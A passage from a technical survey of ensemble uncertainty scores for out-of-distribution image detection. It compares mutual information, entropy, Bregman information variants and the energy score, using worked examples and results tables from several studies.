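The estimates therefore take little compute. Subtracting the average entropy from $T_{\text{members}}$ gives the expected pairwise KL without computing a divergence for each ordered pair, of which there are 400 in an ensemble of 20 members.

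Kotelevskii and Panov conclude that MI is only part of the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the pairwise divergence contains MI. That is true for a single network picked at random from the ensemble. Reverse MI equals $T_{\text{members}} - T_{\text{mean}}$, the extra estimated risk of using one member instead of the mean. An ensemble that classifies with its mean prediction avoids that extra risk, and MI is the whole excess risk of its prediction, to the extent that the members can stand in for the truth. Critics have other objections to MI, including that it violates axioms they propose for measures of epistemic uncertainty.

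### Two images with the same mean prediction

An example with two images and a two-member ensemble shows how the estimates differ. For image A, both members predict (0.5, 0.5). For image B, one member predicts (0.95, 0.05) and the other predicts (0.05, 0.95). The mean prediction for both images is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693.

For image A, every member has the same entropy as the mean, so the average entropy is also 0.693 and MI is zero. For image B, each member's entropy is

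$$-0.95 \log 0.95 - 0.05 \log 0.05 = 0.199$$

and MI is the remainder of the ensemble entropy, 0.495 before rounding. Reverse MI uses the divergences in the other direction, from the mean to each member:

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.05} = 0.830$$

The two members form four ordered pairs. The two self-pairs have zero divergence and the other two have a divergence of 2.650 each, so the expected pairwise KL is 1.325. This equals the sum of MI and reverse MI, as it should.

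| Estimate | A, log | B, log | B, Brier | B, zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk, from members | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Bayes risk or total risk, from mean | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total risk, from members | 0.693 | 1.524 | 0.905 | 0.5 |
| Bregman information | 0 | 0.495 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| Reverse Bregman information | 0 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Expected pairwise divergence | 0 | 1.325 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

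Under the Brier and zero-one scores, all the estimates of total and Bayes risk for image A are 0.5, and all its estimates of excess risk are zero.

The choice of score determines which of these images a detector treats as less familiar. Ensemble entropy is the same for both. Average entropy is higher for image A, while MI, reverse MI and the pairwise cross-entropy are all higher for image B. The algebra can't determine which ranking is right, because that depends on whether unfamiliar images tend to make individual members uncertain or make them confident in conflicting predictions.

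Swapping the arguments makes no difference under the Brier score, so Bregman information and its reverse are equal. Under the zero-one score, the reverse is zero even though the two members predict different classes with 95% confidence. With (0.5, 0.5) in place of the truth, both classes are equally likely, so neither member's prediction is worse than the other's. A detector that used this score would treat image B as if the members agreed on it.

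The difference between MI and the other log-score estimates grows as the members become more confident. If the two members predicted 0.999 and 0.001 for image B instead of 0.95 and 0.05, MI would rise from 0.495 to 0.685, close to its two-member limit of 0.693. Reverse MI would rise from 0.830 to 2.761, and the expected pairwise KL from 1.325 to 3.446. Very small probabilities can therefore dominate reverse MI and the expected pairwise KL, even though they make little difference to the predicted class.

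Gruber and Buettner use another version of Bregman information for classification. They apply it to the logits rather than the probabilities, with the logarithm of the summed exponentials as the convex function, so it is not MI, although both are called Bregman information. For image B it is 0.830, which equals reverse MI because averaging the logits and averaging the probabilities both lead to (0.5, 0.5). In general the two averages differ, so the two scores do too.

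### Average entropy as a bound on Bayes risk

There are two estimates of Bayes risk, and in an appendix to their 2024 manuscript Kotelevskii and Panov argue that $B_{\text{members}}$ is the better one. They assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true probabilities exactly, which they consider mild for a network flexible enough to represent any function. They then state that

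$$-G(\eta) \ \le\ -\frac{1}{M}\sum_i G(p_i) \ \le\ -G(\bar p)$$

If this held, both estimates would be upper bounds on the true Bayes risk, and the average over members would be the tighter one.

The second inequality always holds, again by Jensen's inequality, but the first can fail. Kotelevskii and Panov derive it by asserting that $-G(\eta) \le -G(p_i)$ for every member, which under the log score means that no member has a lower entropy than the true distribution. An overconfident member violates this. If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the Bayes risk is 0.693, but a member that predicts (0.9, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.325.

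Proper scoring rules do guarantee a similar-looking inequality, $-G(\eta) \le R(p_i \mid x)$. It compares the Bayes risk with the member's total risk, which depends on the true label probabilities. In the example, the member's total risk is 1.204, above the Bayes risk of 0.693. The member's entropy is the expected loss if its own predicted probabilities were the true ones, so an overconfident member's entropy is lower than its total risk.

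The argument still fails if we assume that the right parameters exist, because that assumption guarantees only that one possible network has the true probabilities. It doesn't restrict which networks training actually produced. The true probabilities determine whether the average entropy or the ensemble entropy is closer to the Bayes risk. Suppose the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If the true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5), the average entropy underestimates the Bayes risk by 0.368 and the ensemble entropy matches it exactly. If the true probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), the average entropy is exact and the ensemble entropy is 0.368 too high.

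Average entropy can still be justified in a weaker sense. If the truth is a random draw from the same distribution as the members, its expected Bayes risk equals the expected entropy of a member. Hofman and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as this average over possible truths, and need no bound. The estimate is then right on average but can be too high or too low for a particular image. It is too low on average if training makes the members systematically overconfident.

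In OOD detection, this matters most for the images the detector is meant to catch. Networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything they trained on, as the 91% average confidence on random noise showed, so a low average entropy on such an image may reflect overconfidence rather than a clear label. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so an equal error on every image would do no harm, but a larger error on unfamiliar images would lower their scores relative to familiar ones.

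### Why no estimate of excess risk is best

Kotelevskii and Panov conclude that no single estimate is best, and they do not claim a bound for the excess risk. They reason about one fixed prediction $p$, for which the members provide one estimate of total risk and two of Bayes risk. Subtracting each Bayes risk estimate from the total risk estimate gives a larger and a smaller estimate of excess risk, which differ by the Bregman information. If the estimated total risk is too low, they argue, even the larger estimate falls short of the true excess risk, so it is the better choice. If the estimated total risk is too high, the smaller estimate may be closer, but nobody can tell from the image alone which case applies.

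The first half of that reasoning relies on the faulty bound, and it fails in a small example. The truth is (0.5, 0.5), and the members predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.03, 0.97). For the first member's prediction, the estimated total risk is 2.26, below the true value of 2.31. The true excess risk is 1.61, and the smaller estimate of it, 1.57, is much closer than the larger one, 2.17. Knowing whether the total risk was overestimated or underestimated would therefore not be enough to choose between the two excess-risk estimates.

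Image B shows the same ambiguity across all four estimates. The true excess risk under the log score depends on what the truth is and on which prediction the system uses:

| True probabilities | Excess risk of the mean prediction | Average excess risk of a single member |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.830 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.495 | 1.325 |

Each of the four estimates is exactly right in one cell. The system's builder chooses the column by classifying with either the mean or a single network, but the row depends on the unknown truth. If the members err in opposite directions, their mean can be correct, and MI is then positive even though the mean prediction has no excess risk. If one of the members is right, MI gives the correct excess risk for the mean prediction.

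All four estimates also miss any error that the members share. If both members predict (0.95, 0.05) and the truth is (0.5, 0.5), every estimate is zero, but the excess risk is 0.830.

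## The case for mutual information

The algebra doesn't determine which score a detector should use, so supporters of mutual information (MI) base their case on the nature of unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues treat an unfamiliar image as a case of ignorance, which differs from ambiguity because a familiar image can be ambiguous too.

Suppose the training set for an ensemble of digit classifiers contains many sloppy digits halfway between a 4 and a 9, some labelled 4 and some labelled 9. For a new digit of this kind, every member gives each of the two classes about half of the probability. The ensemble entropy is 0.69, which is high for a digit classifier, and more data would not lower it. A detector based on entropy could therefore flag a familiar kind of image. MI is the ensemble entropy minus the members' average entropy, which is also 0.69, so MI is zero. If the image is instead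 a letter of the alphabet, the members have no training labels for anything like it. They can confidently predict different digits, and MI is then high.

This argument holds only if the members of a real ensemble are unsure in the same way about familiar but ambiguous images, and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The second condition fails if the members all become unsure in the same way or make the same confident mistake.

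### From active learning to epistemic uncertainty

MI became a score for classifiers through active learning. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted each new label to reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters $\theta$ as much as possible. The direct way to find the best example is to update the model on every possible label for every candidate and measure the entropy of the parameters each time. With 1,000 candidates and 10 classes, this can take 10,000 updates, and the entropy is usually intractable for a model with many parameters.

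They avoided both problems by using the symmetry of mutual information. The amount that a label is expected to reveal about the parameters equals the amount that the parameters would reveal about the label:

$$\underbrace{H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y)\big]}_{\text{expected gain in knowledge of the parameters}} = \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{ensemble entropy minus average entropy}}$$

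The right-hand side needs only the class probabilities that the current model already gives.

A two-member ensemble shows why the two sides agree. Suppose the members predict (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), and each is equally likely to be right. The entropy over which member is right is 0.693. If the label is the first class, the first member's probability of being right rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.199. The other label reduces the entropy by the same amount, so the expected gain is about 0.495, which is also the MI of the two predictions. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the label gives no information about which member is right, and the gain and the MI are both zero.

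Earlier work had selected examples by the entropy of the prediction alone. In regression with the same noise everywhere, this gives the same ranking as MI, because the average entropy is constant. In classification the average entropy varies, so the rankings can differ. Houlsby and colleagues mention demonstrations in which a learner using entropy alone repeatedly selected points to label near the decision boundary or in noisy regions. A wasted query in active learning corresponds to a false alarm in OOD detection, which supporters of MI want to avoid in the same way, by subtracting the average entropy.

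*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) presented subtracting average entropy from total entropy as a general way to split uncertainty. The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the difference, MI, is the epistemic part. The paper's networks predicted continuous quantities rather than classes. One test used 750 training points, mostly from three clusters, with noise that varied with the input. MI was high in the gaps between the clusters, while total entropy did not distinguish them.

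In another test, on a simulated two-dimensional system, MI was highest in one corner although the data were scarcest in a different one. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the system's behaviour was harder to learn in the first corner, so extra data would help more there. A score that is high where extra data would help most suits active learning, but a detector has to find images unlike the training data, whether or not they would be hard to learn.

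*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with introducing mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and describes how Malinin and colleagues later adapted it to a mismatch between training and test distributions. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes the entropy decomposition as now standard, but argues against relying on it with a theorem that training can destroy an ensemble's epistemic signal even when the loss correctly rewards accurate class probabilities. Neither of these papers tested OOD detection.

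### Mutual information against other measures of disagreement

The main recent evidence for mutual information (MI) comes from Hofman and colleagues, who compared three versions of Bregman information, based on the log score (which gives MI), the Brier score and the zero-one score. They trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. They obtained several predictions per image from a deep ensemble of five networks, from Monte Carlo dropout and from a Laplace approximation, applying the last two only at the final layer. They sampled 10,000 test images for each OOD dataset and repeated everything three times.

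| OOD images | Method | Log (MI) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 86.0% | 85.2% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 82.9% | 82.2% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 84.5% | 83.6% | 80.8% |
| Places365 | Ensemble | 85.6% | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Places365 | Dropout | 83.7% | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Places365 | Laplace | 86.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 87.2% | 86.8% | 77.6% |
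| SVHN | Dropout | 83.5% | 83.0% | 70.1% |
| SVHN | Laplace | 86.5% | 85.6% | 82.6% |

MI has the highest AUROC in all nine rows, but it leads the Brier version by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. For the ensemble on SVHN, the 0.4-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation over the three runs (0.5). The zero-one version scores 10 to 13 points below MI for the ensemble and dropout, and the gap is smaller for Laplace.

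This table compares epistemic scores only with one another, with no column for ensemble entropy, average entropy or any estimate of total risk. Hofman and colleagues conclude that MI performs best for OOD detection, but they have shown only that it is the best of three ways to measure disagreement, not that measuring disagreement is better than measuring total uncertainty.

The supplementary experiments start from larger networks that others had trained, and use dropout and Laplace but no deep ensembles. These are the AUROCs with ImageNet as the familiar data. ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 photographs from earlier work on natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered pictures that mislead classifiers.

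| OOD images | Method | Log (MI) | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Dropout | 71.1% | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| ImageNet-O | Laplace | 78.9% | 71.3% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 87.6% | 75.3% | 72.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 93.5% | 89.2% | 89.4% |
| Places365 | Dropout | 80.9% | 74.4% | 67.1% |
| Places365 | Laplace | 81.1% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| SVHN | Dropout | 96.9% | 58.0% | 85.7% |
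| SVHN | Laplace | 99.4% | 95.6% | 98.3% |

MI again does best in every row, this time often by a wide margin. It also does best in all six comparisons that use Food-101, a dataset of dishes, as the familiar data. In those comparisons, the scores barely differ with Laplace, and all reach at least 99.3%. With dropout, MI reaches 97% to 99%, the zero-one version 92% to 93%, and the Brier version only 79% to 80%.

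Hofman and colleagues suggest that the log score does well because it penalises overconfident predictions, which may help to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. MI has an upper limit, unlike the log loss, but it is more sensitive than the Brier version to small differences between confident ensemble members.

The zero-one version does worse, they argue, because it ignores how confident the members are. An image scores zero whenever all members rank the same class first, so the detector can't rank one such image above another. Suppose 90% of the familiar images and half of the unfamiliar ones score zero. Even if all the other unfamiliar images score higher than every familiar image, the AUROC is only 72.5%, because each tied pair counts as half a success.

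The number of classes may explain some of the larger gaps on ImageNet. If two members are each certain of a different class, MI is 0.69 and Brier Bregman information is 0.5. If each member spreads its probability evenly over ten classes, with no class in common between them, MI is still 0.69 but Brier Bregman information falls to 0.05. An image that makes the members spread their probability over many classes can therefore have low Brier Bregman information even when the members disagree completely. The zero-one version falls by the same factor, though, so this effect doesn't explain why the Brier version did so much worse than the zero-one version on SVHN with dropout.

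Hofman and colleagues caution that AUROC does not separate the quality of a score from the kind of shift in the test images, and that MI's lead should not be treated as universal. The support for MI is also purely empirical. For selective prediction, where a classifier may decline to answer, they prove that the best ordering of the images follows from the total risk under the same loss that measures the errors. They have no matching proof for OOD detection, which has no such loss on class labels. In their active learning experiments, the zero-one version selected more useful examples than MI did, so MI's history in active learning is weak evidence that it suits OOD detection.

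### Mutual information against entropy

Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) compare mutual information with entropy in *Making Foundation Models Probabilistic via Singular Value Ensembles*. They build an ensemble from one large pretrained network by factoring each weight matrix as $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which set how strongly each direction in the matrix contributes to its output. To keep the ensemble small, all members share $U$ and $V$, and each trains only its own singular values and final classification layer. This adds less than 1% to the number of parameters.

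They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. For comparison, they also fine-tuned four complete networks separately as a deep ensemble. The singular value ensemble had four members too. These results come from a single run:

| Ensemble | Score | AUROC | FPR@95 | Mean on ID | Mean on OOD | OOD/ID ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Entropy | 81.9% | 56.7% | 0.451 | 1.247 | 2.8 |
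| Deep ensemble | MI | 82.5% | 57.0% | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 |
| Singular value ensemble | Entropy | 83.9% | 56.5% | 0.578 | 1.728 | 3.0 |
| Singular value ensemble | MI | 82.7% | 58.6% | 0.007 | 0.026 | 3.4 |

Turkoglu and colleagues write that MI is the more informative score for OOD detection. Their AUROCs support this only for the deep ensemble, where MI is ahead by 0.6 points. For the singular value ensemble, their proposed method, entropy is ahead by 1.2 points and has the best result in the table. Entropy also has the lower FPR@95 for both ensembles. With one run and gaps this small, the experiment doesn't show which score is better.

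They also use the last column to compare the two ensembles. The singular value ensemble has the higher ratio under MI, 3.4 against 3.2, and they conclude that its members' disagreement is more concentrated on unfamiliar images. But a higher ratio of means does not imply better separation. Suppose three familiar images score 1, 2 and 3 and three unfamiliar ones score 4, 5 and 6. The ratio of the means is 2.5 and the AUROC is 100%. If the unfamiliar images score 1.5, 2.5 and 20 instead, the ratio rises to 4 and the AUROC falls to 67%. The score of 20 raises the mean a lot, but it affects the AUROC only through that image's comparisons with the three familiar ones.

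The level of MI is no better as a guide. On familiar images, its mean is about sixteen times higher in the deep ensemble than in the singular value ensemble, yet the two ensembles' AUROCs differ by only 0.2 points. In a separate test on flower photographs, Turkoglu and colleagues increased the random differences between the members' starting values from 1% to 10%. MI rose from 0.039 to 0.106 while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 76.3%, so an ensemble's members can disagree more just because they are worse.

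Subtracting MI from the entropy in the table gives the average entropy of the individual members. In the singular value ensemble, this average is 0.571 on familiar images and 1.702 on unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images. In the deep ensemble, it is 0.341 and 0.893. The members' predictions were much less certain on the unfamiliar images, so the average entropy, which MI removes, also carried information about unfamiliarity. An ImageNet study by Xia and Bouganis makes this a general argument against MI.

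### Disagreement and ignorance

A more theoretical objection is that MI does not measure ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) set out six axioms for measures of uncertainty and showed that MI violates some of them. They consider distributions over the possible class probabilities, and an ensemble's predictions are a finite sample from such a distribution. One axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to be highest when the distribution is uniform, which is a common way to represent knowing nothing.

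With two classes and logarithms to base 2, MI can be at most 1. If every probability of the positive class from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, MI is only 0.28. It reaches 1 when only the probabilities 0 and 1 are plausible, with equal weight. Someone in the second case knows that the label is certain but not which label it is. Wimmer and colleagues say that she surely knows more than someone who knows nothing, yet MI is more than three times as high in her case. They conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

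The example is weaker evidence against MI because the uniformity axiom conflicts with another axiom on the same list. That axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to rise when a distribution spreads out around the same mean, or, in a weaker version, not to fall. The uniform distribution becomes the two-point one if each probability $q$ is replaced by 1 with probability $q$ and by 0 otherwise, which spreads the distribution and leaves its mean unchanged. Under the strict version, the two-point distribution should therefore have the higher epistemic uncertainty, as it does under MI. No measure can satisfy both this version and the uniformity axiom, and a measure can satisfy the weaker version and the uniformity axiom only if it gives the two distributions equal uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) also questions whether the uniform distribution should be the more uncertain of the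 two.

Another of their axioms requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when a distribution's mean shifts but its spread doesn't. MI violates this too, since the same differences between predicted probabilities give a higher MI near 0 or 1. The sum of the variances of the class probabilities satisfies the axiom. However, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that the variance of a probability close to zero is necessarily tiny, so a variance-based score barely reflects disagreement about an unlikely class.

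That sum of variances is the Brier version of Bregman information, so the experiments by Hofman and colleagues also test whether satisfying this axiom helps in practice. The score that satisfies it had a lower AUROC than MI in all 23 of their comparisons. A detector only has to rank the images it receives, and a score can do that well without behaving correctly on every possible distribution. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, three of the five people who wrote the axiomatic criticism, seem to accept this. Their later paper cites the criticism and reports MI as the best score for OOD detection.

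MI can still fail in the way the criticism describes. Suppose five ensemble members see an unfamiliar image and give the first class probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, MI is 0.18. If a two-member ensemble confidently disagrees about a difficult but familiar image, giving probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, MI is 0.495. A detector that uses MI would then rank the familiar image as more likely to be out of distribution. How often this happens depends on the ensemble and the images, and can't be determined from the axioms.

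Wimmer and colleagues also ran experiments with ensembles of ten networks and with Laplace approximations, and some of the results support the argument for MI. When they reduced the resolution of CIFAR-10 images, to as little as 3 by 3 pixels, the average entropy rose and MI stayed very low, even as accuracy fell sharply. The lower resolution made the labels ambiguous without making the members disagree much. In a small OOD test, they trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them random polygons. MI rose for both methods. With Laplace, almost all the increase in total uncertainty was in MI, but with the deep ensemble the average entropy rose as well. They report no AUROC for this test, so it doesn't show how well any score separated polygons from rectangles.

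Wimmer and colleagues trained on between 1% and 100% of the available examples. In three of four cases, the average entropy started high and fell as the training set grew, clearly so on CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with the argument for MI, whose supporters subtract the average entropy because they take it to be ambiguity that more data would not remove. Where it fell, part of the average entropy came from having too little training data, so a detector that subtracts it discards some of the evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

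## The case for entropy over disagreement

Mutual information (MI) is an ensemble's entropy minus the average entropy of its members. In 2022, Xia and Bouganis tested whether a detector does better without this subtraction, using ImageNet photographs. MI was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the entropy of a single network, and the members' average entropy did about as well as the ensemble's entropy.

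They were testing the idea that ensemble members disagree more on images further from the training data. They point out that its supporters tend to illustrate it with low-dimensional toy data. Two of the papers they cite for the idea had already mentioned evidence against it. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports that total uncertainty was sometimes the better detector, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) mentions earlier experiments in which entropy outperformed mutual information.

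### Five networks and nine sets of unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis trained five networks with the common ResNet-50 image architecture on 200 of the ImageNet classes. The ensemble misclassified 16.3% of the test images from those classes, while its members misclassified 19.0% on average.

The unfamiliar images come from nine sets. Near-ImageNet-200 contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 training classes. Caltech-45, Openimage-O, iNaturalist and Textures come from other photograph collections. One set contains frames from colonoscopy videos, and another contains microscope images of colorectal cancer. The last two are computer-generated noise and ImageNet-O, the set of photographs that mislead classifiers.

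| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | AUROC, iNaturalist | FPR@95, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, one network | 84.47% | 66.55% | 88.40% | 60.83% |
| Entropy, one network | 85.98% | 62.12% | 89.64% | 59.22% |
| Ensemble entropy | 88.21% | 57.97% | 91.05% | 57.19% |
| Average entropy | 88.07% | 57.48% | 91.67% | 52.31% |
| MI | 83.46% | 78.84% | 81.97% | 90.05% |

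MI has the lowest mean AUROC in the table, below even the simplest score from one network. The gap is wider in FPR@95, where MI is about 21 points worse than ensemble entropy on average and 31 points worse than a single network's entropy on iNaturalist. MI's FPR@95 on iNaturalist is not much better than the 95% expected from a random ranking. Xia and Bouganis don't specify which images count as positive, but the chance level is 95% either way.

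Ensemble entropy is the sum of average entropy and MI, so comparing it with average entropy shows what MI adds. MI added almost nothing on average. Average entropy did slightly better by both measures on Near-ImageNet-200, Caltech-45, Openimage-O and iNaturalist, while ensemble entropy did better on Textures.

These results come from one ensemble, so they don't show how much the ensemble scores would vary if the experiment were repeated. The variation among single networks gives some indication. Two standard deviations of their FPR@95 on iNaturalist came to 3.5 points, far less than the 31-point gap. The difference between ensemble entropy and average entropy is too small to rank the two.

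### Why unsure members rarely disagree

According to Xia and Bouganis, mutual information fails for the same reason that average entropy works. Unfamiliar photographs usually raised the entropy of each network's prediction, which limits how much the networks can disagree, since strong disagreement requires confident predictions of different classes.

A simple bound captures part of this. With $K$ classes, no prediction can have an entropy above $\log K$, and this includes the mean prediction. Therefore

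$$\mathrm{MI} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m) \ \le\ \log K - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)$$

With two classes, members with an average entropy of 0.6 can have an MI of at most 0.09.

With 200 classes the bound is much looser. The maximum entropy is 5.30, and the MI of five members can't exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61. The new bound is stricter than that only if the average entropy is above 3.69, the entropy of an even split over 40 classes. If five networks each spread their probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes, MI still reaches its maximum. Very unsure networks can therefore mathematically disagree completely, so the argument depends on how real networks behave.

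Xia and Bouganis plotted MI against average entropy for familiar and unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar images with high average entropy had quite low MI. Among images with the same average entropy, MI was distributed similarly for both kinds, although slightly higher on Textures. A detector that already uses average entropy therefore gains little from MI. MI also varied much less from image to image than average entropy did, which explains why ensemble entropy and average entropy performed so similarly.

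A two-class example shows how this can reverse a ranking. For a familiar image, one ensemble member predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other predicts (0.5, 0.5). For an unfamiliar image, both members are unsure, with one predicting (0.6, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 0.6).

| Image | Average entropy | MI | Ensemble entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.509 | 0.102 | 0.611 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.693 |

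Both entropies are higher for the unfamiliar image, but MI is five times higher for the familiar one.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) describes a similar pattern in ten five-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. It measures disagreement by the variance of the members' predictions. This variance tended to be higher on the shifted test sets, CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, but the difference almost disappeared among images for which the individual networks' predictions were equally uncertain. Both shifted sets contain the same classes as the training data, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't test it on unknown classes.

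Xia and Bouganis don't use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in their analysis, but their results fit poorly with the usual view that average entropy measures ambiguity and MI measures ignorance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet and found none that gives two scores, each responding to only one kind of uncertainty.

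### The exception of ImageNet-O

Xia and Bouganis found that MI did best on only one set, ImageNet-O. Its makers selected images that belong to none of the classes but that a trained ResNet confidently assigned to one. Xia and Bouganis suggest that such images also make the ensemble members individually confident, which leaves them room to disagree. They did not test this explanation separately.

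Two other studies found the same reversal on ImageNet-O with ensembles trained on the full ImageNet. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) used ten ResNet-50s and reported an AUROC of 54.6% for ensemble entropy and 62.7% for reverse MI. *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) used five ResNet-50s and reported 50.2% for ensemble entropy and 65.7% for MI.

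Entropy was close to chance in both studies, as expected from how ImageNet-O was selected. The dataset keeps only images on which a network was confident, which excludes most of those that entropy would catch. ImageNet-O is therefore a useful test of confident mistakes, but it provides little evidence of how often unfamiliar photographs cause them.

The same thing can happen without deliberate selection. Ryabinin and colleagues also trained ten networks to translate English into German and gave them French sentences. Ensemble entropy had an AUROC of 25%, so it was usually lower on the French sentences than on the English ones, while reverse MI reached 73.6%. Xia and Bouganis cite related work in which translation networks very confidently copied unfamiliar sentences instead of translating them, and measures of disagreement detected this.

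### Ensemble members as separate detectors

An ensemble might detect unfamiliar images better than one network even if its members' disagreement is a poor signal. Average entropy doesn't compare the members, yet it raised the mean AUROC from 85.98% to 88.07%, almost as high as ensemble entropy. Xia and Bouganis conclude that each network is a detector with its own errors, and that averaging their scores can offset those errors. Diversity still matters in this account, because identical detectors would make the same errors, but the score doesn't need to measure it.

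They support the explanation with an inequality. Suppose a linear rescaling turns each network's score $U$ into a probability that the image is unfamiliar:

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x, \theta_m) = a\,U(x; \theta_m) + b$$

Averaging the scores is then the same as averaging these probabilities. If $s$ is the correct answer for the image, ID or OOD, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P(s \mid x, \theta_m)\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m -\log P(s \mid x, \theta_m)$$

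The left side is the averaged detector's log loss, and the right side is the mean of the members' log losses. For example, if three networks give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of being OOD, the averaged detector gives 0.567 and has a loss of 0.57. The mean of the three networks' losses is 0.74.

The inequality doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC, which depends on how the scores rank images. Suppose there is only one familiar and one unfamiliar image:

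| Detector | P(OOD), familiar image | P(OOD), unfamiliar image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Network 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0% |

Averaging lowers the log loss on both images, as the inequality requires. But it also lowers the AUROC, from a mean of 50% for the two networks to 0% for the averaged detector, because the second network's larger errors outweigh the first network's correct ranking.

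The inequality also compares the averaged detector only with the average member, so the best member may still do better. It applies to any score that can be rescaled this way, so it can't explain why one score works better than another. The main support for the explanation is the measured improvement from averaging.

Fang, Tao and colleagues provide more evidence that networks make different detection errors in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). They trained five copies of DenseNet121, a 121-layer image network, on the full ImageNet from different random starts. The networks' accuracies on familiar images were between 74.25% and 74.46%, but they differed widely as detectors. With RankFeat, a score based on a network's internal features, the share of unfamiliar iNaturalist images that the detector accepted (FPR@95) ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%.

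Averaging reduced both the error and its variation. For RankFeat on iNaturalist, the mean FPR@95 fell from 63.1% for single networks to 40.9% for ensembles of four. For the largest softmax probability, it fell less, from 58.4% to 53.4%. Fang and colleagues suggest that internal features differ more between networks than logits do, so averaging them helps more.

They also checked whether the improvement came only from having more parameters. Three DenseNet121s have about 24 million parameters in total, slightly fewer than one ResNet-50, but they generally did better, except with a score based on gradients. In another test, independently trained networks made a better ensemble than copies of one trained network with small random changes to the weights. Both results fit the idea that averaging helps because the networks make different errors.

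### The energy score

If each member is a detector, a better score for one network should also make a better ensemble. Xia and Bouganis tried the energy score, which uses the logits $v_k$ directly:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{v_k}$$

The energy score is computed from the sum of the exponentiated logits, and a higher energy marks an image as less familiar. Softmax divides by the same sum. According to *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025), the energy score resists overconfidence because it does not need that division.

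The division in the softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two images with logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both get the probabilities (0.88, 0.12), so any score based on the probabilities is the same for both. Their energies are −2.13 and −12.13, so an energy-based detector rates the first image as less familiar. This helps if unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller logits.

Xia and Bouganis computed the energy for each network and averaged the results:

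| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | AUROC, Near-ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one network | 85.98% | 62.12% | 78.18% |
| Average entropy | 88.07% | 57.48% | 79.75% |
| Energy, one network | 88.56% | 47.71% | 75.96% |
| Average energy | 90.16% | 43.38% | 77.60% |

Average energy had the best mean results in the comparison. Most of its lead came from using energy as the score, since one network's energy had a better mean AUROC and a much better FPR@95 than the entropy of all five networks. Averaging energy across the networks added another 1.6 points of AUROC. On Near-ImageNet-200, whose classes most resemble the training classes, both kinds of entropy had a higher AUROC than the corresponding energy.

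Fang and colleagues averaged the networks' logits first and then computed one energy from the result. The two methods are related by the same kind of identity as ensemble entropy and average entropy:

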